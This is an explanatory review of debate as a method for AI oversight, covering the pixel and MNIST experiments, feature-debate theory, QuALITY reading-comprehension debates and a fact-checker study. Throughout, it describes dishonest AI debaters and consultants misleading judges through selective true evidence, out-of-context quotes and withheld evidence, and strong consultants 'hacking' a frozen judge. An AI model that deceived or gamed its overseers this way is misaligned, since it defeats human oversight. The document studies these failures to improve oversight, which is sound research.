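Two players look at a photograph of either a cat or a dog, which a third person, the judge, doesn't see. One player argues for cat and the other for dog, so one of them has to lie. The sides are assigned at random, because players who chose their own might both tell the truth. The players can say whatever they like and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

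Alice can use her one pixel as a threat, even though revealing it would give the judge almost no information about the animal. If Bob says a pixel is brown when it is green, Alice can reveal it and win. If she doesn't reveal it, she concedes that Bob told the truth about its colour. Bob therefore has to be honest about the colour of every pixel in the photograph, because Alice needs to catch him only once. But if she reveals a pixel whose colour nobody disputes, she loses the threat, and Bob can lie about colours from then on.

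A debater can admit a pixel's true colour and still lie about what it shows. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't deny that the point is green, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the point is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to explain those points too, and each detail he adds gives Alice another chance to catch him. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it.

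Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win, but they published no counts, so this is only an impression. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, who needs time to invent consistent details. They also conceded that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, which a judge can't settle by looking at a pixel.

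### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

In their formal experiment in 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate without language. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Both debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time to the judge. After seeing either four or six pixels, the judge had to decide which digit it was.

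The judge was a small neural network. The experimenters trained it beforehand to recognise digits from four or six randomly picked non-black pixels, then froze it, so it was never trained on pixels chosen by debaters. On random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six, compared with 10% for guessing.

The untrained debaters used Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries many possible continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. Before each move, a debater ran 10,000 trial continuations and checked the judge network's output on the resulting pixels. This was meant to approximate perfect play by debaters who could look up exactly what would fool this judge.

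One debater was honest and the other had to make the judge choose a wrong digit. The experimenters ran two versions.

- Without precommitment, the liar didn't have to name a digit. The judge picked the likeliest of all ten, and any wrong pick counted as a win for the liar.
- With precommitment, the liar named a wrong digit before the first pixel. The judge then compared only that digit with the true one.

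The liar could name any of the nine wrong digits, so the experimenters played a separate game for each and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Because the search involves chance, nine attempts would have given the liar some lucky wins, so they averaged three runs for each lie to reduce this effect. Without the averaging, the honest debater's win rates with precommitment would have been 87.7% for six pixels and 83.8% for four.

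| Pixels | Rule | Honest debater goes first | Honest debater goes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Random pixels, no debate | – | – | 48.2% |
| 4 | Without precommitment | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | With precommitment | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Random pixels, no debate | – | – | 59.4% |
| 6 | Without precommitment | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 6 | With precommitment | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

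A debater trying to mislead the judge chose half of the pixels in each debate, yet the judge still did better than with random pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie.

### Why the liar has to name the lie first

Precommitment mattered more than two extra pixels. A debate with four pixels and precommitment beat a debate with six pixels and no precommitment by about eleven points.

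In one sample game, the true digit is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have no ink. Those pixels are enough because the honest debater only has to make a 5 look more likely than a 6. If the liar hadn't named a digit, he could have responded to the top right pixels by steering the judge toward a 3, which may well have ink there. The honest debater would then have had to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels.

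Each number the liar gave in the prime-counting game likewise limited what she could say next. Irving and colleagues think this is why short debates can be powerful, since stating the argument in advance narrows the range of arguments the debate has to cover.

Precommitment also shrank the advantage of going second. With four pixels, the honest debater gained about 17 points from going second without precommitment, and about 3 with it. By Kovařík and Carey's speaking-order test, a 17-point gap is a warning sign.

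### Why 8 and 9 were the best lies

The liar still won 11.1% of the six-pixel games with precommitment, mostly by claiming an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels.

The digits on a pocket calculator show why that rule would matter. Each digit is made of up to seven lit bars, and an 8 uses all seven. Suppose the display shows a 5 and the liar says it is an 8. Every lit bar of a 5 is also lit in an 8, so the honest debater could reveal them all without contradicting the lie. Only a dark bar would prove that the digit isn't an 8, and the rules forbid revealing one. The same problem arises if the liar calls a 4 a 9, because every lit bar of a 4 is also lit in a 9.

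Handwriting is less regular than this, and the MNIST judge could also use subtle evidence such as the slant of a stroke. But a liar has an obvious advantage when debaters can show only what is there and the truth depends on something missing. Letting the honest debater reveal a black pixel would have been a simple fix, but the 2018 experiment didn't try it.

### A mathematical model of reveals

Kovařík and Carey's feature debate generalizes the pixel game to a model in which debaters can only reveal facts. These facts, called features, make up the model's world. Each is a number between 0 and 1, such as a pixel's brightness, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correct answer to a question is the value of some function f of these features, also between 0 and 1.

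Both debaters see the whole world. They give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same moment, and then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them. The judge starts with correct beliefs about how common different worlds are, updates on each reveal by the rules of probability, and ends with an estimate f̂. The first debater's payoff is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second debater's payoff is the negative of this. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first debater scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Whoever gave the higher answer wants to push the judge up, and the other wants to push the judge down.

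Debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature and a debater who misreported it would lose as soon as the opponent pointed to it. The unspent pixel in the cat-or-dog game deters lying in the same way. Debaters can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which features to report.

A debater can mislead a judge just by choosing which true facts to reveal. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is safe, and it is. Engineers once found three cracks in it and repaired them all. Bob, who argues that the bridge is unsafe, reveals the first crack. The judge knows that most cracked bridges are dangerous and sides with him. To win the judge back, Alice has to reveal both that engineers patched the crack and that the patch passed inspection. If each debater has three reveals, Bob can show all three cracks while Alice can fully explain only one. The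 judge concludes that the bridge is unsafe, even though every revealed fact was true. Worse, a debater who foresees this will answer "unsafe" from the start, because that answer is easier to win with.

In this case the judge hears too little, but a judge can also be confident at every stage and still be wrong. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of five lamps are lit. Each lamp is lit only 1% of the time, but all five happen to be lit. After seeing one lit lamp, the judge is 96% sure that the number is odd, since the others are probably dark. After seeing a second, the judge is 97% sure that it is even. If each debater has two reveals, whoever goes last can always choose the verdict by showing either another lamp or something irrelevant. Kovařík and Carey's test for the effect of speaking order would catch this, because the verdict flips when the debaters swap order.

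### Independent evidence and limited bandwidth

Kovařík and Carey then look for kinds of questions on which revealing facts works better. In one kind, each fact is a separate piece of evidence, meaning that the facts are independent given the true answer. The judge can then multiply the odds by a fixed factor for each fact revealed. Each debater does best by revealing the strongest facts for their own side, and the order of speaking doesn't matter.

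Even so, the judge sees only the strongest facts. Suppose a defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any evidence. One fact points to guilt and multiplies the odds of guilt by 8. Ten facts point to innocence, and each halves those odds. After using the one strong fact, the debater arguing for guilt has only irrelevant facts left.

| Reveals per debater | Odds of guilt | Judge's belief in guilt |
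|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 1/2 = 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 × 1/8 = 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 8 × 1/32 = 1/4 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 × 1/1,024 = 1/128 | 0.8% |

With one reveal each, both debaters do best to answer 80%, but the correct figure is below 1%. Reversing the order changes nothing, so the test that would have exposed the error in the lamp example misses this one. Although an order effect is evidence that a debate has gone wrong, finding none is poor evidence that the result is correct. In general, the error depends on how much evidence remains unshown on each side, and equal amounts cancel out.

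Independence lets the judge stop early if debaters show their strongest facts first, because each fact then limits how strong the later ones can be. For example, a debater whose latest fact halved the odds and who has two reveals left can at most cut them to a quarter of their current value. If that wouldn't change the winner, the judge can stop.

The other favourable case concerns how much information one reveal can carry. A debater might be able to tell the judge only which half of the range a feature lies in, then which half of that half, and so on. Kovařík and Carey assume that features matter less the further down the list they are. Changing the first feature can move the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on, for some constant L.

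Under this assumption, either debater can force the judge close to the truth. The debater zooms in once on the first feature, then once each on the first two, then once each on the first three, and so on. After n rounds, which take n(n+1)/2 reveals, the remaining uncertainty is at most L(n+2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. Ten rounds take 55 reveals and leave an uncertainty of at most about 0.6% of L. The opponent's reveals cannot undo this, because every true detail narrows the range further.

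The bridge doesn't satisfy the assumption, because a single unrepaired crack can change the answer completely, even if it is far down the list. Real questions often depend on one detail too, such as a clause in a contract or a line in a proof.

The model also makes a simplification that affects all of these results, which is that the judge treats each reveal as if nobody had selected it. The human judge in the cat-or-dog game does consider the debaters' choices, and treats an unused reveal as a concession. The MNIST judge was trained on random pixels, so, like the model's judge, it did not account for selection. A judge who understood that both sides were choosing their evidence might be harder to fool.

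### The 2026 experiments

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so a single debater choosing helpful pixels might have done as well without an opponent. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added a comparison with a single debater. It divided each MNIST image into 36 square cells and let the judge see four. One system, the proposer, named a digit and revealed cells to support it. In debate, a critic chose two of the four cells and tried to lower the judge's confidence in that digit. In consultancy, the proposer chose all four. The proposer named the right digit about 95% of the time in debate and about 90% in consultancy.

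A larger rerun in August 2026 used the same division into cells on six datasets. Three were standard collections of digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The experimenters made the other three by "whitening" these, which removed the simplest statistical differences between the classes, so a judge had to rely on subtler patterns.

The proposer could name any class, unlike the consultant in most debate experiments, who has to defend an assigned answer. It chose the class it could get the judge to believe most strongly. The main measure was the proposer's accuracy, because a developer who uses debate only for training will later rely on the proposer's answers alone.

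In the first set of experiments, the experimenters froze the judge after training it on random reveals and varied how hard the debaters tried to influence it. At full strength, a debater always made its best move. At lower strengths, it picked at random from its best few moves, then its best few dozen, and so on down to a completely random choice. At the lowest strength, the proposer named the class the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

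| Dataset | Average over all reveals | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

*Proposer accuracy with a frozen judge. The debates had four turns.*

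Consultancy got worse on every dataset as the consultant grew stronger, by 3 to 23 percentage points. Some sets of cells make a frozen judge very confident in a wrong class. A weak consultant rarely finds them, but a strong one searches until it does. This is a very simple form of judge hacking, which people worry will also happen when a capable model is trained against a fixed human judge.

Debate prevented most of this decline. The critic controlled half the cells, so the proposer could no longer put together the exact combination that fooled the judge. At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

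But debate hardly beat the average over all reveals, which involves no argument and no opponent. Even when the experimenters chose the best strength for each dataset, with both debaters equally strong, debate was ahead by less than 3 points, and on four datasets by less than 1. Debate could have done much better on the whitened clothing images, where it led the judge to the right class about 74% of the time, compared with 96.8% for cells chosen to support the answer of a classifier that saw the whole image.

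The 2018 experiment's baseline, a single random reveal, was easy to beat. The rerun's judge recognised 60.6% of digits from one random reveal, close to the 59.4% that Irving and colleagues reported for six random pixels. When its predictions were averaged over all possible reveals, the same judge picked the right digit 93.5% of the time. On the ordinary digits, judge accuracy, the measure closest to the one used in 2018, was slightly higher with consultancy (90.4%) than with debate (88.8% to 89.9%).

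The experimenters conclude that, with a frozen judge, the critic mainly limits judge hacking. It keeps the proposer away from the rare reveals that fool the judge, and this alone can explain debate's advantage over consultancy. The frozen-judge results show no sign of the larger benefit expected from the PSPACE theorem.

### Training the judge on selected evidence

The theorem assumes a judge that has limited computing power but makes the best use of it. A network trained on random cells doesn't meet that assumption when it is then shown cells chosen by debaters. In the second set of experiments, the judge therefore learned from the cells the debaters chose to reveal. After each round, the judge was updated using the true class, and the debaters then searched for the best moves against the updated judge. Consultancy and debate had the same search budget of 1,296 evaluations per image.

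When the judge could see which class the proposer had named, consultancy no longer suffered from judge hacking, and debate lost its advantage. Consultancy reached 94.4% on the digits and 75.5% on the whitened clothing images. Two-turn debates reached 93.4% to 94.1% on the digits and 75.4% to 76.2% on the clothing images, depending on the scoring rule. Four-turn debates did worse, at about 88% and 66%, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

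The trained judge had mostly learned to believe the proposer, but it still lowered its confidence when the cells contradicted the claim. That was enough to make the truth the proposer's best choice most of the time. The judge seemed to make little use of the competition between the two sides. Other judges trained on the same kind of debates, but not shown which side had revealed which cell, had nearly the same accuracy.

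When the judge couldn't see the proposer's claim, knowing who had revealed which pixels did help. In two-turn debates on the digits, judge accuracy was 92.3% with this information and 87.0% without it. The judge may simply have used it to work out which digit the proposer had named.

The rerun also showed that committing early can do harm. Under one scoring rule, the critic had to name a class right after the proposer did, before seeing any cells. If the proposer's answer was strong, the critic's best option was to name the same class. Both sides then scored zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to show anything informative. For judges that couldn't see the claims, accuracy on the digits fell to about 58%, roughly what random cells would give, even though the proposer was right around 90% of the time. The experimenters fixed this by having the critic wait until all four cells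 were visible before naming its class.

The liar in the 2018 experiment couldn't escape this way, because the rules assigned it a wrong answer. Precommitment makes a false claim easier to attack, but a critic who is free to agree must commit late enough that it still has a reason to look for a flaw.

In another design, the experimenters trained a judge to say only whether the proposer's claim was correct. This failed in ten of thirteen cases. Proposer accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, while the judge's own training score kept improving. Presumably the judge can score well when the proposer is predictably wrong, because "incorrect" is then always the right verdict.

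### How far the image results reach

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed. They thought training it together with the debaters would be a particularly bad test, because this requires knowing the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. The August experimenters reply that a frozen judge cannot show whether debate works for the reason the theory gives. Both objections seem right. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and hope its skill carries over to questions without them, but *my personal research agenda version 1* warns that this might cause instabilities or new failures.

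The judges in these experiments were also very small networks, and the experimenters don't rule out that larger ones, looking at more complex images, could make better use of an opposing debater. The debaters could point to a cell but not say what it meant, so the honest debater couldn't force the liar to explain one detail after another, which is how honesty wins the cat-or-dog game.

As a minimal substitute, the experimenters let debaters attach a one-bit signal to every cell. The signals had no fixed meaning, but the judge could learn one. Accuracy barely changed. On the whitened clothing images, two-turn debates reached 72.0% with the signals and 71.6% without them. The proposer mostly used its bits to repeat the class it had already named.

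They suspect that arguments help most when the judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to work through it. A judge with unlimited computing power could think of every argument itself and would only need to see the cells. The prime-counting game is closer to the first situation, since the judge can check any one number but not all of them.

Plain averaging may also perform this well only on images. Four random cells of a handwritten 7 usually look more like a 7 than like anything else, so averaging over many such samples gives the right answer. Random lines from a novel would rarely help a judge answer a question about its plot, and averaging over them might lead to the wrong answer.

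## Do verified quotes and fact checks catch a liar in text?

In most debate experiments with text, both debaters read a long story that the judge doesn't see, and software checks that their quotes really come from it. The judge can ask for a quote, just as a judge who can't see a photograph can ask for a pixel. A dishonest debater can't pass off an invented line as genuine, but can still choose which lines to quote and tell the judge what they mean.

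### The hidden-story test

The experimenters usually take their stories from QuALITY, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions about long texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who had read the whole story wrote the questions. Other people then tried to answer them, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the story.

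Debate researchers prefer questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong and all of the unhurried readers got right. Such a question has a clear answer, but readers who skim tend to miss it. The experimenters usually keep only two answer choices, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

High judge accuracy might only reflect what the judge knew before the debate, a problem that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) raises about debate experiments in general. Using obscure fiction hidden from the judge also largely avoids this problem. Before seeing any arguments, judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment put the chance of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

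### What a verified quote proves

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters put their quotes between special tags. A program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels each quote as verified or unverified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes.

The "verified" label on a quote shows that the quoted words appear in the story in that order. If the story contains the sentence "Nobody on board believed that the captain had sold the map", a dishonest debater can quote "the captain had sold the map", and the program will verify it. The honest debater can reply with the whole sentence, but only if there is another round.

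Quoting whole sentences wouldn't solve the problem. The speaker in the story may be lying or mistaken, or a later chapter may reveal that the map was a fake. An accurate quote may also be irrelevant to the question, and checking it can't reveal what the debater left out.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) treats accurate quotation and correct interpretation as separate requirements in ScamCourt, a debate system for detecting scam videos. Software first confirms that each quote is an unbroken excerpt from its source. The judge then compares the debaters' interpretations with the original video. In the hidden-story test, the judge can't make this comparison and has to rely on the opponent to point out a misleading quote.

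### Two experiments that found no benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested the shortest possible debate. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments for correct or incorrect answers, each supported by one to three excerpts. They earned a bonus when a judge in a preliminary group chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for incorrect answers because those are harder to defend.

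In the main experiment, 194 online workers acted as judges. Unlike the judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, they could open the story, but they had only 90 seconds. Each question had three versions, one with only the story, one that added both sides' excerpts, and one that also added the arguments. No worker judged the same question twice.

For about half of the questions, both hurried and unhurried readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. Accuracy followed the same order on the other questions. The excerpts helped even though writers defending a false answer had picked half of them, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

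When the judges could see the arguments, each extra excerpt for an answer made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they distrusted the arguments and had stopped reading them or never started.

The writers in this experiment hadn't replied to each other, so the team ran a follow-up with rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported it later that year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments and could add new excerpts. The judges were the 16 most accurate people from a pilot group of 32. They had five minutes with the story for each judgment, and gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. They could abstain.

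| Rewards for the judge | What the judge saw besides the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining pays below 60% certainty | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining pays below 60% certainty | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstaining pays below 75% certainty | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstaining pays below 75% certainty | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

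*Verdicts after the second round.*

Excluding abstentions, none of the differences in accuracy were larger than chance would explain. In a sample the researchers read closely, about nine in ten rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were attacking, so the writers weren't generally dodging each other's points.

One of these debates shows that a genuine quote may do little to settle which answer is right. In the story, an alien ship has captured some people and pleads with them not to hurt themselves, because its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. The correct answer to a question about the ship's main concern is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's plea, and the dishonest one claimed that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

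In the rebuttal, the debater quoted the ship's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. The debater also pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no excerpt can prove. Similarly, a debater in the image experiments who could reveal only lit pixels couldn't show that a pixel was dark.

Dishonest writers generally did worse when the answer was a matter of fact. Honest writers could point to the relevant passage, while their opponents took facts out of context or made things up. Parrish and colleagues found that both sides could often make a plausible case on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story. They suspect that such questions make this test especially hard for debate.

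### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues got the first clearly positive result with this kind of test in 2023. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 students from its debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The judges never saw the story. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotes. The judge could question both debaters and chose when to stop.

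The judges gave probabilities instead of picking an answer. A judge who ended with probability p on the correct answer scored log₂(p), minus 0.05 for each extra round. For example, a judge who is 90% sure of the correct answer loses 0.15 points, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer loses 3.32. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real degree of doubt.

Judge accuracy was 84% in 154 debates and 74% in 96 consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. The researchers estimated that even people who had read the story would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were flawed or ambiguous.

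The consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than two debaters together, and their sessions lasted longer, so the judge had seen 5.8% of the story by the end of an average consultancy, compared with 3.5% in an average debate. The extra evidence didn't make up for the lack of an opposing debater. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from them. The judge could ask for evidence against the consultant's answer, but if the consultant gave none, the judge couldn't tell whether any existed.

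In a debate, the other side has a reason to supply the missing quote, but this works only if it finds the right one. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could expose a lie in the other's opening statement.

The size of debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant lies. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy was 74% with roughly equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If nine in ten consultants were honest and judges behaved the same way, accuracy under consultancy would be about 85%, as good as under debate. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained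 on human feedback may be right more than half the time.

The same study also tested GPT-4 as the expert, with human judges. Accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is no detectable difference. An opponent added little because judges could usually catch GPT-4 lying without one. They were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. GPT-4 was also poor at choosing evidence, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes.

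The comparison between human debate and consultancy has weaknesses too. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over time. Many debates also shared a story, so they were not fully independent.

### AI debaters and human judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a positive result with AI debaters. Each debate had three rounds, and both debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously in each round. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so debate and consultancy transcripts had the same maximum length.

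The experimenters made the models more persuasive with best-of-N, a method in which the model writes N versions of an argument, a second model rates how convincing each one is, and the judge sees only the best-rated version. Like the judge, the second model couldn't see the story, so it favored arguments that would convince someone who couldn't check them against the full text. The main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16.

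| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judge (GPT-4-Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions. The 60% baseline comes from a separate set of questions. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap between AI judges with and without access to the story.

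The comparison with consultancy is less reliable for the AI judge than for people. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that this judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, the judge could be right at most 60% of the time, even if every consultant it disbelieved was lying. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore partly due to the judge being unusually gullible.

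The human judges made the same kinds of mistakes as in the earlier experiment. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes, although the story often contained a decisive one. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

### What happened as the debaters became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters would make the judge more accurate or easier to mislead. They created 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many arguments each could choose from and whether it revised them after criticism. The debaters played a tournament in which each argued for both correct and incorrect answers. Khan and colleagues could rank the debaters by Elo rating without knowing which answers were correct.

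All else equal, a debater did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with the debater's overall rating. When two copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions, judges were more accurate when that debater was highly rated.

A more persuasive model is also a more persuasive liar, so the effect on judge accuracy depends on whether the honest or dishonest side improves more. Suppose a debater's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the truth. By the Elo formula, the honest copy beats the dishonest copy 64% of the time. If a better way of choosing arguments adds 100 points to the honest rating and 50 to the dishonest one, the gap grows to 150 points and the honest copy wins 70% of the time. If the dishonest rating gains more than the honest one, accuracy falls.

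In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and they improved more at defending wrong answers than correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so optimisation improves them more when they argue for wrong ones. In a debate, the honest side had more room to improve because it often missed the best quotes. Better debaters used more and longer verified quotes and were less likely to make quotes up.

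The range of skill was limited, however. Nobody trained these models to debate, and choosing among 32 arguments worked no better than choosing among 16. Researchers later trained debaters on the same dataset, which exposes the judge to much stronger attempts at persuasion. The models also tended to be honest, and sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues therefore leave open whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

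### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues gave three reasons why they succeeded where the 2022 experiments had failed. Their judges could extend a debate until they were satisfied, so debaters always had to expect another rebuttal. The judges could also ask questions. Finally, they couldn't open the story and had to rely on the debaters, whereas the earlier judges could skim it themselves.

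The 2024 results make the first two explanations less likely and leave the hidden story as the most plausible one. Human judges who read a finished three-round transcript were exactly as accurate as judges who could ask questions between rounds. Additional rounds did not help AI judges, which were most accurate after one or two.

The experiments also tested different things. Judges in the 2022 experiment saw excerpts either with or without arguments, so Parrish and colleagues measured what arguments add to quotes. The later experiments compared two opposing experts with a single expert who might be lying, and all of these experts could quote and argue. Arguments may add nothing to a good set of quotes, even though an opponent helps a great deal against a liar.

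A further test by Khan and colleagues supports this reading. They ran debates and consultancies in which the models could use only arguments, only quotes, or both. The AI judge did best with quotes alone, second best with both, and worst with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could then lie more easily. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because people find debates that include them more natural to read.

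In these experiments, much of the benefit that people might credit to the debate came from the quotes. For this reason, Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell. Even labelling the quotes didn't always work, because AI judges sometimes believed those labelled as unverified, despite their instructions.

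### A judge with a fact checker

Debaters choose which quotes the judge sees. In 2026, a single researcher tested a judge who could choose what to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three page-long descriptions of imaginary continents, covering their political systems, histories and unresolved problems. The researcher also generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The questions required several facts and some judgment, so that no single line would settle them.

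Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question for three rounds. Both could read the description, which was hidden from the judge. After the debate, the judge could send factual claims to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the description. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if the text contradicted it and "not addressed" if it did neither. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much weaker one with 8 billion parameters.

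| Queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the 20-query figure, which covers only 39. A little fact-checking made both judges easier to fool. For the stronger judge, dishonest wins rose from about 6 with no queries to about 30 with two.

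The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two main patterns. In one, the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true, or nearly true, and the oracle answered "no". This pattern accounted for about 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which damaged the honest debater's case.

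In the other pattern, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. About 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

In one debate, the question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country compared with its rival. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the country learned to smelt iron and the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest side conceded that iron output had eventually exceeded the old bronze output, but called the figure misleading because of the cost of the new technology. It also called the lost tolls a temporary setback. Asking the oracle about the iron output or the tolls would not have helped a judge decide who was right, because the debaters agreed on both facts and disagreed about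 how much they mattered.

The dishonest debaters may also have been unusually weak. Without queries, the stronger judge knew nothing about the imaginary world, yet it chose the correct answer 98% of the time. It must have noticed differences in how the two sides argued. Queries could therefore add little to its accuracy but could still reduce it. They would have had more room to help against a better liar. The debaters and the stronger judge all used a model released in 2024, and none of the judges were human.

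The result for 20 queries is even less certain. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 5.3%, as with five queries, there would be about a 12% chance of seeing none in 39 independent debates. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that extensive checking prevents dishonest wins, though that is plausible, since 20 queries can cover much of a one-page text. The researcher couldn't test the weaker judge with 20 queries because asking that many exceeded the amount of text it could handle.

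### When evidence favours the truth

A quote helps the judge more when it would be harder to find for a false answer than for a true one. Suppose debaters can find a supporting quote for 95% of true answers and 80% of false ones. A judge who starts undecided and sees one such quote should be only 54% confident in the answer. If debaters could find such a quote for only 5% of false answers, the judge should be 95% confident, even though software would verify the quote in the same way in both cases.

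The first kind of quote is common in QuALITY. Khan and colleagues recommend the dataset partly because a long story contains many lines that seem to support the most tempting wrong answer. A judge who counts the "verified" label in a debater's favour will therefore give dishonest debaters unearned credit, and more of it the more they quote.

A verified quote is most useful when it contradicts something the opponent has said. If one debater says the captain never left the ship and the other quotes a scene of him in the harbour, the quote directly tests that claim. A judge with two fact-check queries should likewise use them on points that the debaters dispute and that would change the verdict. Checking the easiest or most specific claim instead rewards a debater for including true details that don't matter.

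An unreliable fact checker can also make the honest debater lose under a strict rule. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater to lose if the opponent exposed even one flaw. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, and its errors are independent. If the judge checks five true statements by the honest debater, there is a 23% chance that the checker will reject at least one. The honest debater would then lose unless it could challenge the checker. It can't do that if the judge can only ask for a "yes" or "no", but a judge who sees the relevant passage can notice that it neither supports nor contradicts the statement.

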